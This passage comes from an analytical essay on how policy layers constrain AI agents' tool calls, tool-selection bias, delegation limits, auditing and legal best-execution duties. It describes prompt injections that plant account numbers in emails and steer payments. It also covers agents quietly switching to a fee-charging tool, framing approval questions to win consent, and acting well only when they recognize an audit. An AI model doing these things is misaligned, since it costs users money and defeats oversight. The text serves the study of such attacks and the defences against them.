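This kind of steering is also hard to detect afterwards, because the two headphone buyers leave identical transcripts. An AI judge answered targeted questions about 20 of the conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, although five had led to a clearly worse product. The judge noticed the problem only on a separate item about whether the question put to the user had covered the tradeoff between the products, and all 20 conversations failed that item.

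## Constrained tool calls: tool choice, free arguments and sequences

AI agents also send emails, edit files and pay bills, usually without a payment mandate. They do this through tool calls, which are requests to run a function with specific arguments, such as a payment function with a recipient and an amount. The model proposes each call and ordinary software runs it, so developers can put a policy layer between them to block calls that break the rules. Such layers stop nearly all the attacks in some published tests, but the agent still chooses among the calls that pass.

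### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice in the bills folder and sets a limit of $500. The invoice is for $480 and due in 30 days, with a 2% discount for payment within 10 days. The agent has one tool for reading files and two for making payments: a free bank transfer and a payment app that charges the sender 2.5%.

| What the policy layer checks | Rule for this task | Example of a call it blocks |
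|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Only the file reader and the two payment tools | Emailing the user's bank statements to a stranger |
| Argument values | Amount of at most $500 | A payment of $5,000 |
| Origin of the arguments | Account number must come from the invoice | A payment to an account number planted in an email |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both tool names and argument values. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has read the invoice, the model can limit payments to the plumber's account. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not,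 the new rules take effect at once; otherwise, they need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though every expansion was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

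The solver doesn't check where an account number came from. Suppose an email claims that the plumber has changed banks, and the model narrows the payment rule from any recipient to the attacker's account. The new rule allows fewer calls than the old one, so it would take effect automatically.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design, as using two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program, which here would read the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. The second extracts the values but can't give the first one instructions. The software that runs the program records each value's source and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. Text planted in the invoice can corrupt the extracted values, but it can't add a step to the program.

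*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. The planning model normally sees only a placeholder for untrusted text. If it opens the text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and the software blocks payments that depend on them. On AgentDojo, an unprotected agent carried out 152 planted attacks, while FIDES carried out none. But without any attack, the unprotected agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and FIDES only 52.5%. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the payment once the agent had read the file.

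CaMeL has trouble with the same kind of task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. One was a scoring error, and the other was a payment directed by a document, a case CaMeL's threat model excluded. Four independent systems leave cases of this kind unsolved, which *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets as a general limit of information-flow tracking. Tracking the origin of the account number doesn't help in the invoice example, because the user told the agent to take the number from that file. If a fraudster has replaced the file, the fraudster's number still has exactly the origin the user authorized.

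FIDES can also give the planning model a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because a single bit can hardly carry an attacker's instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that one bit can still decide something important, such as whether somebody has approved the release of a confidential document. For the invoice, the bit might be whether the plumber has finished the work.

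### Newer designs

Several 2026 designs try to keep this protection without blocking as much legitimate work. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorts a tool's arguments into three kinds: those that must match a value in the user's request or another trusted record, those that must come from a named source such as the invoice, and those that are free. It also limits how many times each permission can be used, except for reading tools and permissions marked as reusable.

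On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 43.1% of tasks. On a subset of runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. Li and colleagues built ToolFence and ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test might be less favourable to it.

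*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) automatically translates a company's written policy into rules for tool calls. In simulated customer service, the share of calls that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. However, one set of rules from the development stage would have refused 95.9% of calls in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly.

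### Which of two permitted tools

The invoice rules allow both payment tools, so the agent can choose the app, which costs the user $12 on a $480 payment. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attacker from making an agent favour one valid option over another. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. ToolFence hides providers' descriptions from the model that writes the rules, but the agent still reads them when it chooses a tool.

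Models often favour some tools over others that do the same job. *BiasBusters* (2025) finds that some models favour particular services and others favour certain positions in the tool list. Rewording the instructions changes which tools they prefer but doesn't remove the bias.

Providers can exploit this because they usually write the descriptions themselves. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured how much sales language helps them. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. The listings differed only in the feature under test, and Wang repeated every trial with their order reversed. The sales language contained no checkable information, as in "A world-class weather forecast tool".

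| Difference between the listings | Effect on GPT-5.4-nano | Effect on GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of praise added to one | +44 points | +43 points |
| One superlative added | +31 points | +39 points |
| One checkable specification added | +28 points | +40 points |
| Identical listings, first compared with second | +72 points | +72 points |

The figures are changes in the percentage of trials in which the model chose the tool. A superlative had about the same effect as a checkable fact, and the tool's position had a larger effect than either. The direction of the position effect depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool in an earlier exploratory study.

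Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job, but only when the tools failed a numerical requirement. In one task, the file was 300 MB and the praised tool accepted at most 5 MB. Across four kinds of task like this, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language.

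The main remedy Wang tested was to list capabilities and limits in separate fields instead of prose. On the tasks with numeric limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the right tool in 49% of trials when the listings were in prose and praised the wrong tool. With fields and no praise, this rose to 88%. Removing the praise matters more than changing the format, since prose without praise gave 84%, while fields with the praise left beside them gave 75%.

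In the exploratory study, four of five models chose the promoted tool less often when it was labeled "Sponsored", by 26 to 34 points. A warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude. Agents find tools in directories called registries. Wang recommends that registries list limits as fields, hide sales language from agents and randomize the order. Nobody has tested all three measures together in a working registry.

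The two main models are small, and Wang treats the results as provisional until independent raters have checked the wording. All four kinds of praise combined still had an effect of 35 and 31 points on task types that Wang had set aside. Wang measured which tool the model chose, but not what the choice cost. If payment tools had to include a field listing their fees, an agent could compare 0% with 2.5% directly, but this is an inference from tests on other kinds of limit.

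A user who knows that the bank transfer is free can permit only that tool. This is harder when a language model writes the rules, because it has to assume some plan for the task. Zhou and Zhang note that permissions can fit a plan exactly and still be broader than the task requires. For example, a plan to upload the whole bills folder to a scanning service needs permission to share the folder, even though the agent could read the one invoice itself.

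### Free arguments, omissions and questions

Suppose the rules limit the amount to $500, require the plumber's account number and leave the payment date free. Every payment in this table then passes:

| What the agent does | What the user pays | Who gains compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer within 10 days | $470.40 | |
| Bank transfer on day 30 | $480.00 | The plumber, $9.60 |
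| Payment app on day 30 | $492.00 | The app, $12.00 |
| Payment app on day 30, with the amount set to $500 | $512.50 | The plumber, $20.00, and the app, $0.50 |

Compared with the benchmark outcome in the first row, the user loses up to $42.10. The last payment costs more than $500 because the rule checks the amount in the call before the app adds its fee.

Requiring the amount to match the invoice would rule out the $500 payment. ToolFence can express such a rule, but it leaves free any argument the developer has not marked as sensitive. A developer worried about theft would mark the recipient and perhaps the amount, but might well leave the date free because changing it can't redirect money to a thief. In this example, the choice of date is worth $9.60.

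A policy layer checks only the calls an agent proposes, so it can easily miss a step the agent leaves out, such as checking whether the user has already paid the plumber. Costa and colleagues describe a test in which the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. It completed the task only because it skipped the description, since reading that untrusted text would have caused the policy to block the password change.

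Some designs can require one step before another. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks each proposed call against the agent's whole record, so a rule could block the payment until the agent has searched for an earlier one. The rule has no effect on an agent that never tries to pay. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call if all the calls so far form the beginning of a permitted sequence. An agent can therefore read the invoice and stop without violating the policy, even if the user later owes a late fee. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to CaMeL partly to cover liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens. Unless such a requirement has a tight deadline, the agent can still choose when to pay.

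The agent also has some control over when to ask the user. In Progent, a blocked call can end the task, prompt a question to the user or return an error so that the agent tries something else. Shi and colleagues used the error message in their tests. With that option, an agent could try the bank transfer with a wrong argument, receive an error and switch to the app without telling the user. In *AgentLTL*, one of the milder settings blocks a call with a warning but runs it if the agent immediately repeats it exactly.

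Asking the user more often doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent writes the question. Suppose it asks, "The transfer failed. Pay through the app for $12?" A user who doesn't know that a corrected transfer would work will probably say yes. Li and colleagues note that users already accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose settling in advance when an agent may act alone. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that pass four tests:

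D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}.

Here σ means that action a fits the request, ε that it relies on acceptable evidence, π that it follows the permitted procedure and ι that the agent has the authority to take it. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks for approval at its boundary. Outside it, the agent refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. In one example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip alone if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The envelope makes clear when the agent needs approval, but the agent can accept a fare increase of either $40 or $190 without asking.

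### When every step passes

Armesto and Kolb also state that authorizing each step of a task doesn't authorize the whole. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ is inside the envelope only if

a₁ ∈ D₁, …, aₖ ∈ Dₖ and G(a₁, …, aₖ) holds,

where G covers the sequence as a whole, including the order of steps, the total risk and who does what. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and also approve payments, but forbid the same person from doing both for one payment. Their framework is conceptual and includes no experiments, and the result follows almost directly from the definition. It still identifies a weakness in any policy layer that checks calls one at a time.

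Suppose the user lets the agent pay household bills of up to $100 each and sets no limit on the total. Fifty payments of $100 would all pass, and the user would have spent $5,000. Armesto and Kolb suggest demanding more certainty for more serious actions, but if this applies only to single calls, an agent could avoid the strict test for a $5,000 payment by splitting it into fifty payments that each face a lenient one.

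The next table compares three kinds of rule for a month in which the user has genuine bills of $60, $80 and $95. All three keep the $100 limit per payment. The cumulative rule also caps total payments for the month at $300. The sequence rule requires every payment to match the amount and recipient of a bill in the folder, and lets the agent pay each bill only once.

| Rule | What the software must remember | Most the agent can spend | Most it can spend if someone adds 50 fake bills of $100 |
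|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | Nothing | No limit | No limit |
| Cumulative | The total so far | $300 | $300 |
| Sequence | The bills the agent has read and paid | $235 | $5,235 |
| Cumulative and sequence | Both | $235 | $300 |

The cumulative rule limits the damage but lets the agent pay for things the user never bought. The sequence rule prevents this, but it is only as reliable as the bills in the folder. Using both rules adds little burden and covers most of what each misses alone.

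Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of a single call. Capping total spending would therefore depend on the language model lowering the limit correctly after each payment. ToolFence can limit the number of payments, so allowing five payments of up to $100 each caps the total at $500. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily keep a history and check rules against it, but they did not test this.

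Other 2026 designs use the history directly. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block a network connection after the agent has read sensitive files, even if it would allow either action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that an approval screen can reveal that a payment is going to a forbidden account just by highlighting the recipient, but it must also show the earlier steps for a user to recognize a cumulative violation.

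Keeping a history doesn't have to slow agents down much. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes rules that track the state of each retail order, and its median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

A total limit is harder to enforce when several agents share it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires each agent in a chain to pass on less authority than it received. This limits each helper but not their combined spending, so an agent with a $300 budget could give ten helpers $200 each, for a total of $2,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each helper checks the balance and reserves money in one indivisible step before paying.

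A timeout can lead to a double payment, as in the earlier sneaker example, so the reservation should stay in place until the payment service confirms what happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by switching tools or splitting the payment, so the new request no longer looks like a repeat.

### Many users, one slot

An agent service may act for thousands of people, some of whom want the same thing. Suppose four users ask it to book a clinic's only Saturday appointment. Each has authorized the booking, so the call passes the policy check whichever user the service chooses. A policy layer that checks only one user's task can't detect favouritism. The service has much the same power as a block builder who decides which trade runs first.

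No published experiment appears to have tested equal users competing for one slot, so this calculation is an inference. Because only one user can get the appointment, the benchmark could be each user's chance of getting it under a fair rule. If the appointment is worth $60 to each of four users and the service draws lots, each has a one-in-four chance, worth $15.

Now suppose the service secretly sells priority to one user for $30.

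| | Value under a lottery | Value if one user buys priority | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who pays | $15 | $30 | +$15 |
| Each of the other three | $15 | $0 | −$15 |
| The service | $0 | $30 | +$30 |

The other three lose $45 in total, and each sees only that the appointment was no longer available. Serving people in the order they asked would prevent the sale, but only if the service also checks for appointments equally often for everyone. If it checks the clinic's calendar every minute for one user and every hour for the rest, the favoured user will usually come first.

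The service could also be unintentionally unfair. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, argue that an agent with several users needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts. Without one, they suggest, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. They tested 26 models on tasks that had such a rule, such as following the more senior of two colleagues. On a 100-point measure of choosing the right instructions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. Nearly all the models also carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Models that make these mistakes when given a ranking are unlikely to treat users of equal rank consistently.

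Ordinary software, rather than the model, can apply the rule. When agents compete for shared computing resources, *LeaseGuard* (2026) gives the current holder a lease and records who may take the resource away, instead of leaving this to the model's judgment. A similar record would prevent the clinic's appointment from being quietly reassigned to a user who asked later. But a lease protects whoever gets it first, so the service would still need a separate rule, such as a lottery, for choosing that user.

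## Setting bounds and checking execution afterwards

A wide permission lets an executor take value from the user, but a narrow one can keep it from using what it knows. Economists call this the delegation problem. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces it to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the user can't pay the executor according to what it chooses, and can only decide which choices to permit. The executor then picks the permitted choice it likes best.

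### How wide to make the permission

Suppose an AI agent books a hotel room. The right amount to spend depends on what the agent finds, and the user thinks any amount from $100 to $300 is equally likely to be right. The agent earns a commission, so it always wants to spend $40 more than the right amount. Spending too little is as bad for the user as spending too much by the same amount, and the harm grows with the square of the error.

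The best limit is a cap of $260, which is $40 below the highest amount that could be right. The agent reaches this cap whenever the right amount is above $220. In those cases the right amount is $260 on average, so the cap is neither too high nor too low. In general, if the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between L and H, and the agent wants to spend b too much, the best cap is

H − b, provided b is less than (H − L)/2.

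If b is larger than that, the agent's knowledge doesn't help the user, who does best by fixing the amount at the midpoint.

| What the user permits | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Exactly $200 | $58 |
| Up to $200 | $47 |
| Up to $260 | $34 |
| Any amount | $40 |

A cap of $200 is worse than no cap, because it often rules out a better room that would have been worth the money. Even the best cap helps only a little, because in 60% of cases the right amount is below $220 and the agent still overspends by the full $40.

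Alonso and Matouschek show that a single range is the best permission when the agent's preferences are close enough to the user's. Otherwise, leaving a gap between permitted amounts can help. If the user permits only $120 or $280, an agent that would like to spend $160 will settle for $120, because $280 is further from $160.

The best range also depends on how much the user knows. Laussel and Long (2019), who study how tightly a constitution should bind politicians, find that greater uncertainty about future circumstances justifies a wider range. In the hotel example, if the right amount could be as high as $500, the best cap would rise to $460. Users may also not know how biased an agent is. They could offer agents a choice of terms to find out, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap for all agents is best if large errors are harmful enough to the user.

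A user who doesn't know which circumstances are likely can't choose a cap by its average performance. Any fixed cap will do badly in some circumstances, and a random cap spreads that risk. *Random Cap* (2026) identifies conditions under which a randomly drawn cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies permissions that combine a default option with a randomly drawn range.

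The result in *Random Cap* depends on the agent's bias being constant. Many commissions are a percentage of the price, so the bias probably grows with the price, and a random upper limit may not be enough. For more complicated choices, finding the best permitted set is computationally hard in general, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. The paper also cites a result that a simple threshold can achieve at least half the best possible value if the agent's bias meets a certain condition.

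Leaving an executor any freedom makes sense only if it knows something useful to the user. A hotel agent does, and so does a solver looking for a route. A block builder deciding whose trade runs first usually knows nothing that would help the user, so the user loses little under a strict ordering rule.

Limits can also change while a task is under way. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that the user set an outer limit and that software narrow or widen the agent's authority within it as evidence about the agent's reliability changes. A trading agent tested in calm markets might lose the right to trade without approval when prices become volatile. Each authorization carries a version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still in a queue when version 42 takes effect, the software rejects the order. Shajari tested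 this only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed but not how much it would save users.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Even the best cap leaves most of the overspending in place, so the user also needs a way to detect it. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies what participants in an auction can detect. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60, but an auctioneer who invents a bid of $99 can charge $99. The winner sees only their own bid and the price, and the other bidder sees only that they lost, so neither can tell that the $99 bid was invented.

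Akbarpour and Li call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. The second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can overstate the second-highest bid. If the winner bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can report a second bid of $99 and charge that instead of $60. This extracts an extra $39 without exceeding the winner's $100 limit.

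Auctioneers can be tempted to overcharge. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who had charged an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The auctioneer's wife found out the day after the sale and was upset. She could see all the bids because she worked in the business, but the customer could not.

Two common auctions are credible:

- In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a fake lower bid can't raise the price. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.
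- In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. Bidders can simply stay in until the price reaches their true value. A fake bid might make the last real bidder drop out, which deters the auctioneer. But the auction can take many rounds.

Akbarpour and Li prove that if an auction maximizes the seller's expected revenue and charges only winners, it cannot have all three of these advantages: a single round, no need for bidders to guess, and credibility.

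The ascending auction protects bidders only while the auctioneer doesn't know their limits. If an AI agent reveals that its user will pay up to $100, the auctioneer can safely push the price to $99. The negotiation experiments showed that agents often reveal such limits.

Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. This would be harder for a shopping agent under AP2, because the merchant signs the price. But the signature proves only that this offer existed, not that the agent had no cheaper offer from someone else.

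Distrust can also change how people bid. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, ran laboratory auctions in which a participant played the seller and kept the revenue. When the seller could cheat, most bids fell between the predictions for a first-price auction and those for an honest second-price auction. Bidders evidently bid lower to allow for cheating, which would also reduce the revenue of an honest seller they distrusted.

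### What signed bids and public commitments add

Suppose the auctioneer has to show the winner a signed copy of the second-highest bid. It can no longer pretend that the person who bid $60 had bid $99, because it doesn't have that person's private key. But it can create a new key and sign a $99 bid as a fictitious bidder. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, see no hope of keeping fake bidders out of online auctions. Their design makes fake bids risky instead:

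1. Each bidder sends a commitment, which hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it later.
2. The auctioneer forwards the commitments to all bidders.
3. The bidders reveal their bids, and the auctioneer forwards these too.
4. Anyone who committed to a bid but doesn't reveal it pays a fine to the winner.

The auctioneer now has to choose its fake bids before it sees the real ones. Without the fine, this would hardly matter. The auctioneer could commit to fake bids of $70, $80, $90, $99 and $110, wait for the real bids of $100 and $60, and reveal every fake except the $110. The winner would still pay $99.

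With a fine of $50 for each hidden bid, the auctioneer would gain $39 from this but pay $50. It could avoid the fine by committing only to the $99 bid, but if the highest real bid turned out to be $80, the auctioneer would have to either hide the fake bid and pay the fine or reveal it and lose the sale.

The fine must outweigh the possible gains from cheating. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that such a fine exists if very high valuations are rare enough. For a broader class of valuation distributions, a fine can make the gain from cheating as small as desired but can't always eliminate it. For some distributions, in which extremely high valuations are more common, no fine is large enough, even with a single bidder.

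The auctioneer's control over messages is another weakness. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) shows that an auctioneer who forwards commitments privately can make its fake bids depend on real ones. For example, it can get one bidder to reveal a bid before it has sent all the commitments to another bidder. If bidders broadcast their commitments to everyone, the auctioneer can't do this, and the auction becomes credible for many of the distributions where it wasn't before. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) puts the commitments and deposits on a public ledger and extends the method to some auctions with several winners. A bidder who doesn't reveal in time loses the whole deposit, so an honest bidder could lose it because of a failed connection.

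A solver auction could use the same method to prove that the best submitted bid won. The method couldn't prove that the winner offered as much as it could afford, because a solver's costs are private. To apply the method to shopping agents, merchants would have to post their offers to a shared log before the agent chose. An auditor could then see whether the agent had ignored a cheaper offer, but only if the merchant had posted it.

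### Four ways to check execution

Most executors don't use credible auctions, so users and regulators have to judge their choices from records. The available methods need different data.

| Method | Data it needs | Where it has no benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference price | Arrival time, amount received, fees and an independent price | Tokens without a reliable outside price; goods that differ in quality |
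| CoW's rules for solvers | All orders and bids in the batch, and the state of the pools beforehand | Trades that no pool or rival solver could fill well |
| Bonds and penalties | Proof of a breach, and somebody with the power to take the money | Poor choices that break no rule |
| Rerunning the choice without the commercial incentive | The request, the options, the model and its instructions | Options that have disappeared; users whose preferences are unknown |

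The natural reference price is the market price when the order arrived, as in the US execution measure described earlier. A single trade's shortfall against that price is weak evidence of cheating, because the market may have moved on its own. With daily volatility of 4%, prices typically move about 0.33% in ten minutes. If an executor takes ten minutes to fill each order and secretly keeps 0.05%, an auditor would need about 180 independent trades before the average shortfall was twice its standard error. If the executor fills each order in 12 seconds, four trades are enough, so requiring fast execution also makes cheating easier to detect.

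The shortfall still includes the executor's legitimate costs. Comparing several executors on similar orders helps separate costs from excess profit, but not if they all overcharge by the same amount.

### Rules and bonds for solvers

CoW's ban on moving surplus from one order to another is easier to enforce when other solvers have bid on the same orders. Suppose a winning solver fills Ann's and Ben's orders together and gives Ben the entire $40 surplus. If a rival offered to fill Ann's order alone with a $15 surplus, she has lost at least $15. Without such a bid, an auditor would have to work out what her order could have earned from the pools. That calculation leaves out solvers' private inventories, so it may understate her loss.

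Under CoW's rules, solvers should also at least match the price available from a set of ordinary pools. This works well for common tokens and modest amounts. But in the $50 million Aave trade, an auditor who compared only the available quotes would have approved a loss of about 90%. For very large orders, the rules also need an outside market price and a provision for refusing the trade.

A solver's bond gives whoever enforces the rules something to take. If cheating earns g and the chance of punishment is p, the penalty F deters a solver that cares only about money if

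p · F > g.

A solver that takes an extra $20 per order and is punished one time in 50 will be deterred only if it expects each penalty to exceed $1,000. No one can collect more than the solver's bond. If a solver can cheat on many orders before the first review, or on one very large order, it may earn more than the bond and leave.

The failure costs proposed by Watts and colleagues avoid the detection problem because the ledger records whether a solver delivered. The ledger doesn't record whether a price was bad, so somebody has to decide what a good price would have been, and the solver will argue that its route was reasonable. Attackers may also respond to penalties by hiding better, as they did on Solana after staking pools began withdrawing deposits.

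Penalties don't work the same way on AI agents because, as Shajari notes, agents don't respond to careers and reputations as people do. The penalty therefore has to fall on the company that runs the agent. If that company is liable for measured losses whether or not it intended them, it also has a reason to check its agent for habits that seem harmless, such as choosing the first item on a list.

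### Rerunning a choice without the incentive

An auditor can give an agent the same request and options twice, once with the commercial incentive and once without. CAVEAT did this with promoted products, while TourMart compared a commission-driven sales message with a plain statement. If the purchases differ systematically, the auditor can tell that the incentive affects the choice, even without knowing which product was best for the user.

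The auditor has to decide what to remove. Switching off a marketplace's promotions shows how easily the marketplace can steer the agent, while removing an instruction to maximize commission shows what the agent's own operator has added. Neither test detects a bias that is present both with and without the removed item, such as a preference for a certain position on the page.

One run isn't enough because the same agent can choose differently each time. Suppose an agent buys the best product 80% of the time without the incentive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 80 runs of each version. Detecting a drop to 75% takes about 1,100 runs of each.

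This is practical for regulators and large retailers but not for one customer with a disputed purchase. By the time the customer complains, the seats may have sold out and the operator may have updated the model. The operator would have to save the options, instructions and model version at the time of purchase. The operator could also make the agent behave well whenever it recognized an audit, so test requests should look like ordinary customers' requests.

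Even a clear difference between the two versions doesn't give the size of a user's loss if the products differ in quality.

### Best execution and trading ahead

Stockbrokers have legal duties that go beyond following instructions. In the United States, Rule 5310 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. FINRA's Rule 5320 generally prohibits a firm from trading ahead of a customer. If a customer wants to buy a share for up to $10, the firm can't buy it for itself at $9.98 unless it immediately fills the customer's order at the same price or better.

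MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms to take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for clients, considering price, costs, speed and the likelihood of execution. EU market abuse rules can treat a client's pending order as inside information, so a broker who trades on it may break the law. MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, imposes a similar duty to get the best result on companies that execute crypto orders for clients.

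These duties are mostly about effort and procedure, so a bad price doesn't by itself prove a breach. Evidence that brokers route orders to collect rebates suggests that the duties also haven't removed every conflict of interest. Under MiFID II, a firm that follows a client's specific instruction has met its duty for whatever the instruction covers. If the user names the exchange, for example, the executor doesn't have to look for a better one. A detailed mandate could therefore narrow the executor's legal duty as well as its freedom.

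ESMA argued in July 2025 that similar concerns apply to MEV. In conventional markets, front-running is considered unlawful because it exploits non-public information and violates an intermediary's duty to its clients. ESMA says that operators of private channels and trading apps can see blockchain transactions before others do, and that block proposers have a temporary monopoly on ordering them. It therefore disagrees with the argument that blockchains are different because their pending transactions are public. It suggests looking at these advantages in information and power to decide which MEV is harmful. It also warns that wallets and apps may send users' transactions to favoured traders for a fee without telling the users.

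That analysis does not impose a ban. According to ESMA, MEV has no legal definition, and MiCA neither mentions it nor is meant to deal directly with decentralized finance. But MiCA requires reports of suspicious orders and of suspicious behaviour in how a blockchain reaches agreement. Under proposed technical standards, companies subject to MiCA may therefore have to detect and report some MEV.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

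US prosecutors first tried to apply fraud law to an Ethereum MEV exploit in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. The jury deadlocked in November 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and the related conspiracy charges. She directed the clerk to close the case without a retrial, according to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026).

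The brothers ran an Ethereum validator and targeted bots that carry out sandwich attacks. In April 2023, they placed eight transactions as bait, and the bots bundled their own trades around them. The brothers' validator then signed a block header, a summary of the block, with two fields set to zero. The relay that held the block didn't check those fields and sent the block's contents to the validator. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own and made about $25 million.

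The bots' trades had depended on the order of their bundles, which their signatures did not fix. In an example from the trial, a bot spent $2.3 million in USDC on $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens, which it was meant to sell after the bait trade. The brothers interrupted the sequence before the bot could sell them.

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. Chowdhary reports that Clarke found the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The brothers' trades contained no misrepresentation either and did not take place on a regulated market whose rules prohibited such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

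Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, reports that crypto lawyers welcomed the defeat of the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center had worried that it would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. Clarke also compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, whose charges for exploiting the trading platform Mango Markets had been overturned on similar grounds.

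The ruling shows why fraud law is poorly suited to most within-bounds extraction. A builder that sandwiches a trade usually tells the user nothing false. A shopping agent that falsely says "this is the cheapest flight" is easier to challenge, because the traveller relies on the statement. The ruling doesn't make MEV exploits legal, however. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it violated laws they hadn't been charged under.

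### Do these duties cover AI agents?

A broker can't avoid its duties by letting an AI agent place the orders. The same should be true of a crypto company that executes clients' orders under MiCA. It is less clear which duties apply to a company that only supplies software for users to sign their own trades.

No US or EU rule appears to impose a general duty of best execution on companies whose software agents shop for ordinary goods. A human agent normally owes loyalty to the person they act for, but it is unsettled when a company whose software acts for a user owes the same duty. That may depend on the company's terms of service and on what it promised.

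Consumer law prohibits deception, and EU rules require search services to disclose when sellers have paid for a higher ranking. Disclosure is a much weaker protection than a duty to choose well, and it had no clear effect on people's choices in the e-book experiment.

A company could accept a stronger duty by contract. It could promise to ignore commissions when ranking products, keep the records needed to rerun a purchase, and refund the difference if an auditor finds that the same product was available for less. This would be fairly easy to enforce for identical products, but for flights or hotel rooms that differ in quality, the contract would also need a rule for comparing them.
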